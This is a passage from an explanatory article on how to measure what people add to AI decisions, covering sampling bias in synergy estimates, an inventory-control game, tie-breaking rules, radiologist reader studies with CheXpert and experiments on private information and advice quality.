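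Suppose an AI system, a team of analysts and the two combined are each right on 75% of alerts in the long run. Synergy is measured against the better of the AI and the analysts, so the true synergy is zero. An experimenter tests the AI on 15 alerts drawn at random, and its score will typically miss 75% by about 11 points in one direction or the other. For simplicity, assume that the experimenter knows the analysts' accuracy exactly. If the AI scores 86% by chance, the combination is compared with the AI and appears to lose 11 points. If the AI scores 64%, the combination is compared with the analysts, at 75%, and appears to break even. Errors in the AI's score can therefore create apparent losses but no apparent gains to offset them. Over many such experiments, the average result is a loss of 4.5 points.

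In general, let δ be the true gap between the two single arms and σ the standard deviation of the chance error in the measured gap. If that error follows a normal distribution,

average false loss = σφ(δ/σ) − δΦ(−δ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ the share of it below a given point. When the two arms are equally good, the false loss is about 0.4σ. It shrinks quickly as they move apart. With 15 alerts, it falls to 1.1 points if one arm is truly 10 points better, and to 0.2 points if it is 20 points better. With 500 alerts, it is only 0.8 points even when the arms are equal.

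Vaccaro and colleagues report that some experiments in the 2024 collection estimated accuracy from as few as 15 images and others from as many as 500. Their model allows for differences between participants but not for the error that comes from a limited number of test cases, so the pooled loss probably includes some false loss. False loss is unlikely to explain all of the pooled loss. Where the AI was stronger, people with AI scored 0.74 standard deviations above people alone and 0.54 below the AI alone. The AI was therefore more than one standard deviation ahead of people alone, and chance seldom changes which arm scores higher when the gap is that large.

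Human marginal value avoids the problem because the baseline is always AI alone. A team that wants to measure synergy can use one set of cases to decide whether people alone or AI alone performs better, then use another set to compare the combination with the better of the two.

### An inventory game with and without people

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people did add value to the AI. Participants in a classroom played a game based on real sales data from the clothing company H&M. In each round they saw a product's description, the stock on hand, the orders on their way and past demand, and chose how many units to order. They earned a margin on every unit sold, paid to store unsold units, and lost any sale they couldn't fill.

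Two automated systems could also play the game. One was a standard algorithm that estimates demand from past figures, sets a target stock level and orders enough to reach it. It assumes that demand follows a stable pattern and that orders arrive when promised. In the other, a language model read the algorithm's recommendation, the product description and the date, and could override the recommendation.

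Each of the 69 participants managed three products, one under each of three arrangements, with products and arrangements paired at random. In one arrangement, participants saw the algorithm's recommendation and placed the order themselves. In another, they also saw the language model's recommendation and its reasons. In the third, the language model placed the orders, and participants could send it written guidance every four rounds.

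The score is total profit divided by the profit from meeting all demand with no stock ever left over, so a score of 1 is almost impossible.

| Automated system | Person's role | Without the person | With the person | Human marginal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Places each order | 0.376 | 0.466 | +0.090 |
| Algorithm and language model | Places each order | 0.482 | 0.534 | +0.052 |
| Algorithm and language model | Gives guidance | 0.482 | 0.464 | −0.018 |

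The two gains are unlikely to be due to chance. The small loss in the last row could be, but people who gave guidance clearly did worse than people who placed the orders with help from the same language model. What a person adds therefore depends on their role as well as on the person and the AI. Baek and colleagues note that a better way of turning written guidance into orders might narrow the gap.

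The order records suggest where the gains came from. People departed from the language model's recommendation most after sudden jumps in demand. In summer, they ordered fewer blazers than it recommended, and as autumn approached they ordered more. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the algorithm kept counting them as stock in transit. The language model didn't always detect this, and people ordered more to make up for the missing goods.

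These results come from one classroom and three products. The participants were volunteers whose results didn't affect their grades, and they completed 187 of the 207 planned games. The statistical tests account for differences between people, but three products are too few to show how the results would vary across the products in a warehouse.

The experiment also had no true human-alone arm. Baek and colleagues use that label for people who saw the algorithm's recommendation but not the language model's because, they say, many companies already work this way. This doesn't affect the human marginal values, which don't require a human-alone arm. But it limits the claim of synergy to the finding that people with the language model beat both the language model and people with the algorithm. The experiment didn't measure how people perform without any advice.

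### How many people beat both

A group's average can show synergy even if no individual outperforms both the AI and their own unaided score. Suppose half of a group score 0.40 alone, the other half score 0.60, and the AI scores 0.50. If the weaker half copy the AI and the stronger half ignore it, the group's average with AI is 0.55. This is higher than the AI's score and the group's average without AI, which are both 0.50, but each person has only matched the better of their own score and the AI's. A company could get the same result by replacing the weaker half with the AI.

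To rule this out, researchers would need to know how each person would have done in the same game with and without the AI, but a person can play a game for the first time only once. Baek and colleagues prove that two separate groups are enough to establish a minimum share of people who beat both, as long as random assignment makes the groups comparable.

The proof relies on counting overlaps. Call the better of a person's own score and the AI's score their best solo result. Suppose 80% of people have a best solo result of 0.50 or less, and 70% of people score above 0.50 with the AI. These shares add up to 150%, so at least 50% of people must belong to both groups. Each of them scores above 0.50 with the AI and no higher than 0.50 without the combination. The same argument works for any threshold t, so the researchers choose the one that gives the highest minimum:

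share who beat both ≥ the largest value of Fₐ(t) − F_b(t)

Here Fₐ(t) is the share of people whose best solo result is t or less, and F_b(t) is the share who score t or less with the AI. Baek and colleagues also show that this minimum is the highest that can be derived from these two distributions alone.

| Product | Minimum share who beat both | 95% interval | Average gain over best solo result | 95% interval |
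|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.5% | 36.0% to 80.5% | +0.048 | 0.004 to 0.091 |
| 2 | 30.2% | 12.0% to 58.0% | −0.012 | −0.037 to 0.009 |
| 3 | 35.9% | 15.6% to 66.0% | +0.022 | −0.034 to 0.074 |

Baek and colleagues conclude that at least 30% to 60% of people benefited, depending on the product. The evidence is good for the first product, where the average gain is also clearly positive, but weaker for the other two.

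Each combination of arrangement and product had only about 20 players. Two groups of that size can differ by 15 or 20 percentage points somewhere on the scale by chance, and the formula uses the largest difference. That difference also can't be negative, so an interval that excludes zero is weaker evidence of a real difference than usual.

People can also beat both scores once by chance. Suppose they changed the language model's orders at random, and half ended up slightly above its score and half slightly below. On the second product, about 70% of the people working without the language model did no better than it did alone, so the formula would give a minimum of at least 20% (70 − 50), even though nobody had contributed anything. To find out which analysts reliably improve on the AI, a team needs many decisions from each of them.

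### Judging first or seeing the AI at once

The inventory players saw the recommendations before they placed an order. In many other experiments, people give a first answer before they see the AI's, and this difference in timing affects how they behave.

Seeing the AI's answer straight away can pull people's judgment towards it, an effect called anchoring. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), the AI was right on 60% of cases and people working without it on 61.9%. When the AI was wrong, people who had seen its answer did worse than people who hadn't. This didn't show in overall accuracy, which was almost the same with AI (61% and 61.9% in the two conditions the researchers considered most promising) as without it.

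Judging before seeing the AI's answer protects people from anchoring on it, but they then tend to stick with their first answer. *Beyond AI advice* estimates how people in ten datasets responded when the AI contradicted them. They switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of cases where it was right, and kept their own in 80% of cases where it was wrong. They therefore rejected most of the AI's errors that they knew enough to catch, but also many of its correct answers.

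Having people answer before they see the AI's score lets experimenters measure how the same people perform alone and record every change of mind. However, the marginal value measured this way may not apply to an analyst who normally sees the AI's score immediately.

A team can measure the effect of order by randomly assigning analysts to one procedure or the other and giving both groups the same alerts. One of the ten datasets comes from an experiment that compared procedures this way, in which 531 people predicted whether offenders would be rearrested. Some saw a risk score straight away, and others made a prediction first and could revise it after seeing the score.

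Asking for a first judgment doesn't work for every task. Baek and colleagues point out that in a sequence of decisions, each choice changes the situation for the next one. An analyst who disconnects a server in the first minute of an incident can't handle the rest of the incident as if she had left the server running.

### Combining independent judgments by rule

Experimenters can also use a hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI system judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

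*Beyond AI advice* compares this rule with giving people the AI's advice, using more than 41,000 recorded judgments on skin lesions, bowel examinations, fake videos, news headlines and other material. The researchers formed every possible pair of people who had worked without AI, applied the rule to each pair, and counted the correct results. The rule was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points.

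The gain came from cases in which the AI was right. The tiebreaker sided with a correct AI 71% of the time, twice as often as people changed their answers when the AI correctly disagreed with them. But the tiebreaker rejected wrong AI answers only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who judged the case before seeing the AI's advice. The rule improved results overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. A security team that employs analysts mainly to catch the AI's rare but serious mistakes could get worse results by adopting it.

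Beating advice is also easier than beating the AI. If the two people and the AI make independent errors, the rule gives the same answer as a majority vote among the three. With p_H as each person's accuracy and p_AI as the AI's,

accuracy of the rule = p_H² + 2p_H(1 − p_H)p_AI

The first term covers cases in which both people are right, and the second covers cases in which the AI and exactly one person are right. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the rule is right 82.6% of the time, so the people add 2.6 points. If people's accuracy stays at 70%, they stop adding anything once the AI's accuracy passes about 84.5%. In the dataset on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. The formula gives 69.5% for the rule, which is 17.5 points less than the AI alone.

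Nobody in these datasets worked under the rule. A real tiebreaker would know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed, and might treat the case differently. The rule also needs more labour, because between 22% and 49% of cases went to a second person. Part of its advantage over advice may come from that extra person, so a fairer test would give the advice arm a second person too.

### A control arm with a second AI

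A positive human marginal value may also come from giving the case a second review, rather than from having a person do it. Another AI system might have corrected the same errors as the analyst, perhaps at a lower cost. To test this, experimenters can add an arm in which a second AI replaces the analyst. It receives the same case, the first AI's output and the same instructions, and makes the final decision.

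Suppose the first AI is right on 80 of 100 alerts, and an analyst who sees its output is right on 84. If a second AI takes her place and the result is 82, that AI could have supplied 2 of the 4 points she added. Her marginal value over the first AI alone is still 4, but the case for paying her to review these alerts rests on the other 2, along with any legal or practical reasons for having a person there. This arm needs no extra participants, and researchers can run it on the same cases after the human part of the experiment ends.

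A second AI that only reviews the first one's answers may be too weak a baseline for measuring what people add. Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, tested 48 pairs of language models on mathematics, general knowledge, programming and reasoning. In each pair, one model answered a question, and the other read the answer and either kept or corrected it. The models then swapped roles, which gave 96 combinations. In only 9 of these were the reviewed answers more accurate than those the stronger model gave alone.

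The reviewers tended to follow the answer they had read. Zhang and Shrestha looked at questions that the reviewer could answer correctly by itself but the first model got wrong. After reading the wrong answer, the reviewer gave the right one only 40% of the time when it was the stronger of the two models, and 17% when it was the weaker. Reviewing a question a second time doesn't explain these errors, because reviewers that read their own correct answers kept more than 90% of them.

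When the two models answered separately and a small statistical program chose between their answers, accuracy was 4.2 points higher than when the stronger model reviewed the weaker one's answers, and 2.7 points higher than when the weaker model reviewed the stronger one's. This method also cost less for every pair of models and was 1.2 points more accurate than the stronger model alone. However, the program had to be trained on questions with known answers. Simply picking the answer with the higher average word probability was 3.7 points less accurate than using the stronger model alone.

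A fair control should therefore include two versions, one in which the second AI reviews the first AI's answers and one in which the two answer separately. It should also report how well the second AI does alone. In one pair, Qwen3-8B reviewed Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics and raised its accuracy by 33.2 points, but Qwen3-8B alone would have been another 6.4 points better. If a second AI is likewise more accurate alone than when reviewing an alert scorer, the security team should replace the scorer with it and measure the analyst's value again.

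Zhang and Shrestha tested models of between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters, mostly without extended reasoning, on questions that a program could grade. Stronger models may be less affected by a wrong answer, so a team should run the control with the best model it could use.

The inventory experiment contains one such control. The score rose from 0.376 to 0.466 when a person had the final say over the algorithm's recommendations, and to 0.482 when the language model had it instead, so the language model did at least as well as people at that step. People then added another 0.052 by reviewing the language model's orders, but no second language model was given the same task. Baek and colleagues found that people and the language model improved on the algorithm through the same kinds of reasoning, such as noticing a change in demand or a lost order, so a second model might have found some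 of what the people found.

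## Experiments that give or withhold information

Experimenters control what people see to find out whether a low human marginal value comes from a lack of private information or from poor use of it. If analysts decide better once they have a list of travelling staff, the list contains useful information and they can use at least some of it. If their decisions don't improve further when they also see an accurate AI score, they are probably combining the list and the score badly.

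### Reader studies

Radiologists test new tools with reader studies, in which a group of doctors (the readers) interpret past cases under two or more conditions, such as with and without an AI system. The analysis treats both the readers and the cases as samples, because a hospital wants to know how other doctors would do with other patients. If a thousand radiologists read the same ten X-rays, the results would be precise for those ten but would be a poor guide to performance on other X-rays. The margin of error therefore has to account for chance in the choice of both cases and readers.

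When every participant works in every condition, differences in skill cancel out, so the study can need far fewer participants. Suppose a security team wants to compare alert handling with and without an AI system. Analysts are right on 75% of alerts on average, their skill varies with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and each has time for 60 alerts. If 40 analysts split into two groups of 20, the standard error of the difference (the typical chance error) is about 3.1 points. If all 40 instead handle 30 alerts with the AI and 30 without, it falls to about 1.8 points. The two-group design would need about 120 analysts to match that. These figures assume that the AI changes every analyst's accuracy by the same amount. If it doesn't, the reduction in participants is smaller.

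Readers can also judge the same cases in every condition, which cancels out differences in difficulty between cases. But a radiologist who saw the AI's answer for a patient last week may repeat it when she reads the same X-ray without the AI. Her unaided reading then benefits from the AI too, so the AI appears to make no difference. A washout, a pause between the two readings, gives her time to forget the AI's answer.

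### Two kinds of information, four conditions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) applied these methods in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists and the cases of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospitals. Every reading included a chest X-ray, and the researchers gave or withheld two other kinds of information.

The experiment gave or withheld two kinds of information besides the X-ray. The first was the patient's clinical history, which consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. This history helps a radiologist interpret the image. For example, a pale patch on a lung X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood, and pneumonia is more likely if the patient has a persistent cough, while cancer is more likely if there is no cough. The second was a set of predictions from CheXpert, an image classifier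 that Stanford researchers published in 2019 and trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. CheXpert estimates the probability of each of several findings from the X-ray alone, so the clinical history is private information that only the radiologist can use.

Giving or withholding the history and the AI output produces four conditions: X-ray only, X-ray with history, X-ray with AI, and all three. This two-by-two design shows how much each kind of information affects accuracy and whether that effect depends on having the other. Suppose analysts are right on 70% of alerts with neither a travel list nor an AI score, 76% with the list, 80% with the score and 82% with both. The list raises accuracy by 6 points without the score but only 2 points with it. This may be because the AI has already dismissed most of the alerts that the list explains, or because analysts who have a score stop checking the list.

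The radiologists estimated the probability that each finding was present and recommended treatment or follow-up where relevant. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (patches where something other than air fills the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The radiologists made 20,960 readings in total and judged both findings in each.

Before starting, the participants saw the AI's accuracy figures and 50 examples of its output, and had to answer questions about the instructions correctly. Their accuracy matched that of the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the X-rays for patient care, which suggests they took the task seriously. Some could also earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, but this had no detectable effect on how well they did.

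### Three designs that check one another

Agarwal and colleagues divided the radiologists among three designs because each has a weakness that the others can help to rule out.

| Design | Radiologists | Readings each | Procedure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different cases | 159 | 60 | 15 patients in each condition, in random order, with no patient repeated | No comparison of the same doctor on the same patient |
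| Washout | 33 | 240 | The same 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart | Radiologists may remember earlier readings |
| Second look | 35 | 100 | 50 patients, first without the AI and then with it | A second look may change the answer by itself |

In the different-cases design, each radiologist sees a patient only once, so memory of a patient can't affect the results. But experience in one condition may still affect the next. To check this, the researchers analyzed only each radiologist's first condition in the different-cases and washout designs. The effects were statistically indistinguishable from the main results. However, the standard error of the AI's effect was 0.018 in this check, compared with 0.004 in the full data, so the check could have missed a moderate difference.

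The washout design gives both an aided and an unaided answer from the same doctor for the same patient, which the researchers needed to study how radiologists change their minds. They tested whether two weeks was long enough by checking whether earlier AI predictions still affected the radiologists' answers. Radiologists moved towards the AI's prediction when they could see it in the current session, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier one. This is good evidence that they had forgotten the predictions, but not that they had forgotten the patient or the clinical history, which may be more memorable than a list of probabilities.

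In the second-look design, radiologists give their unaided answers before they see the AI's predictions, so the predictions can't influence those answers. But every aided answer is also a second reading. The other two designs help address this problem by randomizing the order of conditions. In those designs, practice made radiologists faster, but the researchers found no sign that it made them more accurate. The AI's effect on accuracy also didn't differ detectably between designs or sessions.

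The designs also differ in their participants. The 33 radiologists in the washout design were unpaid staff of a Vietnamese hospital group, because few others would commit to several months of sessions. Their follow-up recommendations were right 68% of the time, compared with 76% and 79% in the other two designs. Differences in results between designs could therefore come from the participants rather than the procedure.

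### What the information was worth

The score for each judgment is the gap between the radiologist's probability and the reference standard, which is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent. A radiologist who gives an absent finding a 20% probability has a gap of 0.2. With only the X-ray, the average gap was 0.226. The table shows how this average changed, along with the distance between the radiologist's probability and the AI's and the time spent per patient.

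| Information added | Gap to reference standard | Distance from AI's prediction | Time per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical history | −0.009 | −0.001 | +8 seconds |
| AI predictions | +0.003 | −0.040 | +6 seconds |
| Extra effect of having both | +0.001 | +0.002 | −1 second |

Clinical history reduced the gap by 4%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The AI's predictions did not reduce it on average, and with a standard error of 0.004, a benefit of more than about 3% is unlikely. Answers moved about 18% closer to the AI's predictions, so the radiologists did not ignore the AI. It did not save them any time either.

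The AI's predictions were good enough to have helped the radiologists. The researchers compared the AI with the radiologists by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the finding is given a higher probability than one without it. The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining the AI's predictions with the radiologists' unaided answers gave an AUC of 0.88, so the radiologists also had information that the AI lacked.

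The zero average combines effects in opposite directions. Seeing the AI's prediction made the radiologists more accurate when it strongly indicated that a finding was absent, but less accurate when it fell in the middle of the range. An ideal decision-maker would never do worse with more information, because she could always ignore it.

Agarwal and colleagues also report that the AI helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were confident that a finding was absent. This evidence is weaker because the researchers grouped cases by the radiologist's unaided answer, which contains some chance error. A radiologist who happens to give a healthy patient a probability of 2% on one reading will tend to give a higher figure on another, with or without an AI. The aided reading will therefore look worse even if the AI had no effect. Grouping cases by the AI's prediction avoids this problem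 because the prediction is the same in every condition.

About 48% of the radiologists did better on average with the AI. That is roughly what chance would produce if the AI had no effect on anyone, so we can't use this figure to identify a group of doctors who should use the AI.

### How radiologists combined the evidence

To find out what went wrong, the researchers fitted an equation that describes how each radiologist's answer changed. It uses odds, the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so separate pieces of evidence can simply be added:

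log odds with AI = b × log likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction + d × log odds without AI

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the AI makes that prediction when the finding is present than when it is absent. A ratio above 1 is evidence for the finding, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it. The weight b measures how strongly the radiologist responds to the AI, and d measures how much of her earlier judgment she keeps. An ideal decision-maker has b = 1 and d = 1, and calculates the likelihood ratio given everything she already knows about the patient.

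The estimated weights were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. Suppose a radiologist gives a finding a 20% probability and then sees an AI prediction that is six times as common when the finding is present as when it is absent. If the AI's evidence were independent of hers, she should multiply her odds by 6, from 0.25 to 1.5, which gives a probability of 60%. With the estimated weights, she would reach only 32%. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, which means giving the AI too little weight compared with one's own judgment.

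The AI made some answers worse because the radiologists seem to use a likelihood ratio that treats its prediction as independent of their own evidence, even though both come partly from the same X-ray. Automation neglect can't explain this harm. When d is 1, a person who gives the AI too little weight moves in the right direction but not far enough, so she gains less than she could but never does worse. The estimate of d is 0.88, which is close to 1 but not equal to it.

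This can push an answer in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have a finding. A radiologist sees a suspicious patch on an X-ray and gives the finding a probability of 50%. The AI's prediction is 30%. That is twice the usual rate, so it looks like evidence for the finding, and with the estimated weights she would raise her answer to about 56%. But the AI's prediction is based on the same patch and is lower than hers. If only 40% of patients with this pair of answers have the finding, she should have lowered her probability.

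When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists gave higher probabilities if they saw it than if they didn't, whereas an ideal decision-maker would have given lower ones. An equation that ignores the shared evidence fitted the radiologists' behaviour much better than two versions that account for it. This mistake resembles the double counting in the model by Amin and colleagues. In that model, more overlap narrows the range of AI quality where the combination beats both the person and the AI.

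Fitting the equation was difficult because nobody can observe everything a radiologist notices in an X-ray. The researchers used her unaided probabilities as a substitute, and trained a statistical model to predict the reference standard from those probabilities and the AI's. They used 11,420 pairs of aided and unaided judgments from the washout and second-look designs. To correct for random variation in a radiologist's answers, they used other radiologists' readings of the same patient. The estimates could be wrong if she noticed something relevant that her probabilities didn't reflect.

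The evidence for automation neglect also depends on how literally one takes the radiologists' stated probabilities. Some people say 30% when they mean something closer to 10%. When the researchers converted each radiologist's probabilities into the rates at which findings were actually present, the weights became b = 0.60 and d = 0.64, meaning the radiologists gave the AI and themselves nearly equal weight. The version of the model in which radiologists ignore the evidence they share with the AI still fitted best, so there is stronger evidence that they overlook this overlap than that they undervalue the AI. The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis.

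They also leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood how the AI works. This distinction matters by the standard that Hullman and colleagues propose. A doctor can't learn from accuracy figures and 50 examples how often the AI is right when she has already seen something suspicious, so even a perfect reasoner might not have known how to adjust for the overlap.

### Dividing cases between people and AI

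If radiologists use the AI's predictions badly, a hospital may do better by dividing the cases between radiologists and the AI. Agarwal and colleagues used the AI's prediction for each case to calculate whether the case should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. The best choice minimises the cost of errors plus the cost of the radiologist's time, which they set at $10 per patient.

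For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if missing a finding costs less than about $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should handle more cases, up to 51%, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. When the AI is confident that the finding is absent, its prediction helps radiologists, but they are still less accurate than the AI alone, so human marginal value is negative. When the AI is uncertain, radiologists do better than the AI, especially if they don't see its prediction. Too few patients had AI predictions above 80% to determine who should handle those cases.

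The policy would be different if the radiologist were an ideal decision-maker. The AI would still decide cases where a second opinion couldn't change the outcome, but she would see its prediction in all the others. Withholding the prediction makes sense only because these radiologists made mistakes in using it, so training that corrected those mistakes could reverse the recommendation.

Nobody in the experiment worked under the recommended policy. Radiologists who knew that the AI had already removed the easy cases might become more suspicious of the rest. The calculation also covers one finding at a time, while a radiologist normally checks an X-ray for everything. If the AI decides on one finding and a doctor still has to look for the others, the hospital saves little of the doctor's time.

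In a later experiment on fact-checking, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) also found that the AI should decide the cases where it is confident and people should decide the rest. Unlike the earlier policy, their best policy shows people the AI's prediction, but this added a negligible benefit once the AI was deciding the confident cases. They attribute people's weak response to the AI more to overconfidence in their own information than to distrust of the AI.

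### Changing the reference standard

All these results depend on a panel of five chest specialists from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Each specialist gave probabilities for all 324 patients after seeing the X-ray and the clinical history, and the reference standard counts a finding as present if the average probability exceeds 50%. The researchers couldn't use later medical outcomes because many findings have no definitive test. Doctors can confirm an enlarged heart, for example, only by imaging, surgery or autopsy. They also order further tests mostly for patients who already look ill.

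Expert opinion can be wrong, and in about 30% of judgments the panel's average was not statistically distinguishable from 50%. Agarwal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with other standards. Two of these used the other participants' readings in place of the panel, with about 16 readings per patient made with the history. The effects below are changes in the gap, so negative numbers are improvements. Their standard errors are 0.003 or 0.004.

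| Reference standard | Effect of AI | Effect of history | Radiologists less accurate than the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, present if average is above 50% | +0.003 | −0.009 | 78% |
| Panel, present if average is above 30% | −0.001 | −0.011 | 78% |
| Panel, clear cases only | +0.007 | −0.004 | 61% |
| Panel, average used as a probability | −0.006 | −0.007 | not reported |
| Other participants who saw the history | +0.008 | −0.014 | 43% |
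| Other participants who saw only the X-ray | +0.019 | +0.003 | 48% |

The AI does better than most radiologists when judged by the panel's standard, but not when judged by the participants' standard. The participants may share tendencies that the panel lacks, which would make them look better when judged by one another. Or the panel may share some of the AI's tendencies, which would make the AI look better when judged by the panel. The experiment can't show which standard is closer to the truth.

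The benefit of clinical history is also uncertain. It is largest when the people who set the diagnostic standard saw the history, and it disappears when they saw only the X-ray. Some of the benefit may therefore reflect agreement between people who read the same history. But if the history does help with diagnosis, a standard set without it is worse and would unfairly penalise radiologists who used it. The same difficulty would arise in a study of alerts if the experts who judged each case had the same travel list as the analysts.

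The finding that the AI doesn't help is more robust. On five of the six standards, its estimated effect is harmful or close to zero. On the sixth, which uses the panel's average as a probability, the estimated effect is an improvement of about 3%.

The AI's age also limits the conclusions. CheXpert dates from 2019, and a separate analysis of the same experiment appeared in 2024, so the readings are at least two years old. An AI that also read the doctor's notes would leave radiologists with less private information. The weights in the updating equation describe how people responded to a list of probabilities, and people might respond differently to a system that explains its answer. Agarwal and colleagues say that their advice to have people work next to AI rather than with it may not apply to generative AI.

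### Private information about houses and products

Two other experiments gave people information that the AI lacked, but on tasks with numerical answers. In *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024), participants estimated house prices with help from an AI. Some also saw a photograph of the house, which the AI had not used. Those who had both the photograph and the AI's estimate achieved synergy.

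Hemmer and colleagues also propose a way to describe the room for such gains. In their example, an AI gets 13 of 25 cases wrong and a person gets 15 wrong, including 5 that both get wrong. The person alone is right in 8 of the 13 cases the AI gets wrong. Correcting the 5 shared errors would take an answer that neither reached alone, perhaps by combining what each knows. When the two work together, they make 9 errors, a net gain of 4 out of a possible 13. They correct 6 of the AI's errors, 3 that the person got right alone and 3 that both got wrong, but they also get 2 cases wrong that the AI had right.

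Counting the cases that the AI gets wrong and a person working alone gets right can overstate what the person can add. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin will be right on about half of the AI's errors, but has no way of knowing which ones. The count shows what could be achieved by choosing between the two answers with hindsight, so it is usually higher than the best an ideal decision-maker could do before the outcome is known.

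The second experiment tested how well people use private information when they have it for only some cases. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, had online participants predict demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. The researchers expected participants to combine their own estimates with the algorithm's in fixed proportions, whether or not they knew something the algorithm didn't, which the paper calls naive advice weighting.

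For example, suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 units for each of two products, and a manager's own estimate is 140 for both. For the first product, she knows about a promotion that the algorithm's data don't include. For the second, she is guessing. If she always averages the two numbers, she will predict 120 for both products. Her prediction should have been close to 140 for the first and close to 100 for the second, so she relied on the algorithm too much for the first and too little for the second.

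The participants did tend to behave this way, and it increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. Two further experiments tested remedies. Telling people which factors the algorithm used, but not how it used them, reduced their error by 25%. Encouraging people to start from the algorithm's prediction and depart from it only because of private information reduced error by 34%.

The house-price and demand results are compatible because they measure different things. Hemmer and colleagues reported a success when they compared people working with an AI against people alone and the AI alone. Balakrishnan and colleagues reported a failure when they measured how much accuracy people lost by weighting advice in a fixed way. A person working with an AI can do better than either would alone and still fail to use half of what she knows. Both sets of results support the view that private information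 can improve on an AI's prediction, and the demand experiments also indicate that people need help to recognise when they have such information.

The radiologists behaved much like the people predicting demand. Having the clinical history didn't detectably change how far they moved towards the AI's prediction, although radiologists with extra information should usually rely on the AI a little less. In the best-fitting equation, their response to a given AI prediction also doesn't depend on what they have already seen in the X-ray.

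Overlap between the person's evidence and the AI's may explain why the house-price participants gained from the AI and the radiologists didn't. A photograph that the AI never used is easy to recognise as new information, and adjusting a price for it requires no knowledge of how the AI works. A radiologist looking at the same X-ray as the AI has to work out which part of its prediction she has already taken into account. The experiments also differ in their participants, tasks and scoring, so researchers need to test this explanation directly by keeping the task the same and varying how much evidence the person and the AI share.

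## Experiments that vary the quality of information and advice

An experiment that compares people's decisions with and without one AI system's advice measures what people contribute at only one level of AI accuracy. A team that expects its AI to improve, or its logs to become less complete, also needs to know how that contribution would change.

Let e be the AI's error rate, h the share of its errors that a person corrects, and k the share of its right answers that the person changes to wrong ones. The override identity then becomes

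human marginal value = e × h − (1 − e) × k

The invented analyst from the first section corrected 9 of the AI's 20 errors, so h is 45%, and changed 5 of its 80 right answers, so k is 6.25%. If both rates stayed the same while the AI changed, her marginal value would be:

| AI-alone accuracy | Human marginal value |
|---|---|
| 60% | +14.3 |
| 70% | +9.1 |
| 80% | +4.0 |
| 90% | −1.1 |
| 95% | −3.7 |

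Her contribution would end once the AI was right on about 88% of alerts. In practice, h and k will probably change with the AI's accuracy. She may check less carefully when the AI is usually right, which lowers h, or she may stop doubting its correct answers, which lowers k. Researchers have to test several levels of accuracy to find out which happens and where her contribution starts and ends.

### Three things to vary

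Experimenters can vary the evidence that the person and the AI both see, for example by deleting a random share of the log entries before either of them reads an alert. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of alerts with complete logs, and the analyst working with the AI is right on 89%. When a third of the entries are missing, the AI's accuracy falls to 70% and their joint accuracy falls to 76%. The analyst improves accuracy by 6 points when logs are incomplete but doesn't improve it when they are complete, so the team should send her the alerts with incomplete logs. If missing entries caused her to make the same errors as the AI, her contribution would stay near zero however many entries were missing.

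Experiments can also vary the evidence that only the person sees. Some analysts might receive a complete, current list of travelling staff, others a list with half the trips missing, and others a list that is six months old. If analysts trust the old list as much as the current one, the old list will cause harmful overrides. Telling a random half of the analysts how reliable their list is, much as intelligence services grade their sources, would show whether a warning prevents these overrides.

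Finally, experimenters can keep the evidence the same and vary the AI's advice by using a different model, changing a model's instructions, or changing the rule that turns its output into a recommendation. A worse AI may make different kinds of errors as well as more of them. If the extra errors are absurd, people will catch more of them, and the experiment will overstate how well people would cope with a system whose errors are plausible.

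### Good and poor advice from the same model

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, varied the advice by giving one model two sets of instructions. In November 2023, 991 online participants forecast six quantities for the end of that year, such as the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble. Two groups could discuss the questions with GPT-4-Turbo. For one group, the model's instructions described the methods of unusually accurate human forecasters. For the other, the instructions were to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened before.

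A control group used DaVinci-003, an older and weaker model instructed not to make forecasts. This group therefore differed from the others in both the model and what it was allowed to do. Only the comparison between the two GPT-4-Turbo groups isolates the quality of the advice.

The researchers also asked both versions of GPT-4-Turbo for forecasts without a participant. The table shows how far these forecasts were from the true value, followed by the average error of the people in each group. People's errors are in units of the control group's standard deviation on each question.

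| Question | Good assistant alone | Poor assistant alone | People with good assistant | People with poor assistant | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 6% | 13% | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Migrants crossing the Mediterranean | 20% | 471% | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Bitcoin network's computing rate | 49% | 57% | 2.10 | 1.47 | 1.99 |
| Commercial flights | 4% | 46% | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
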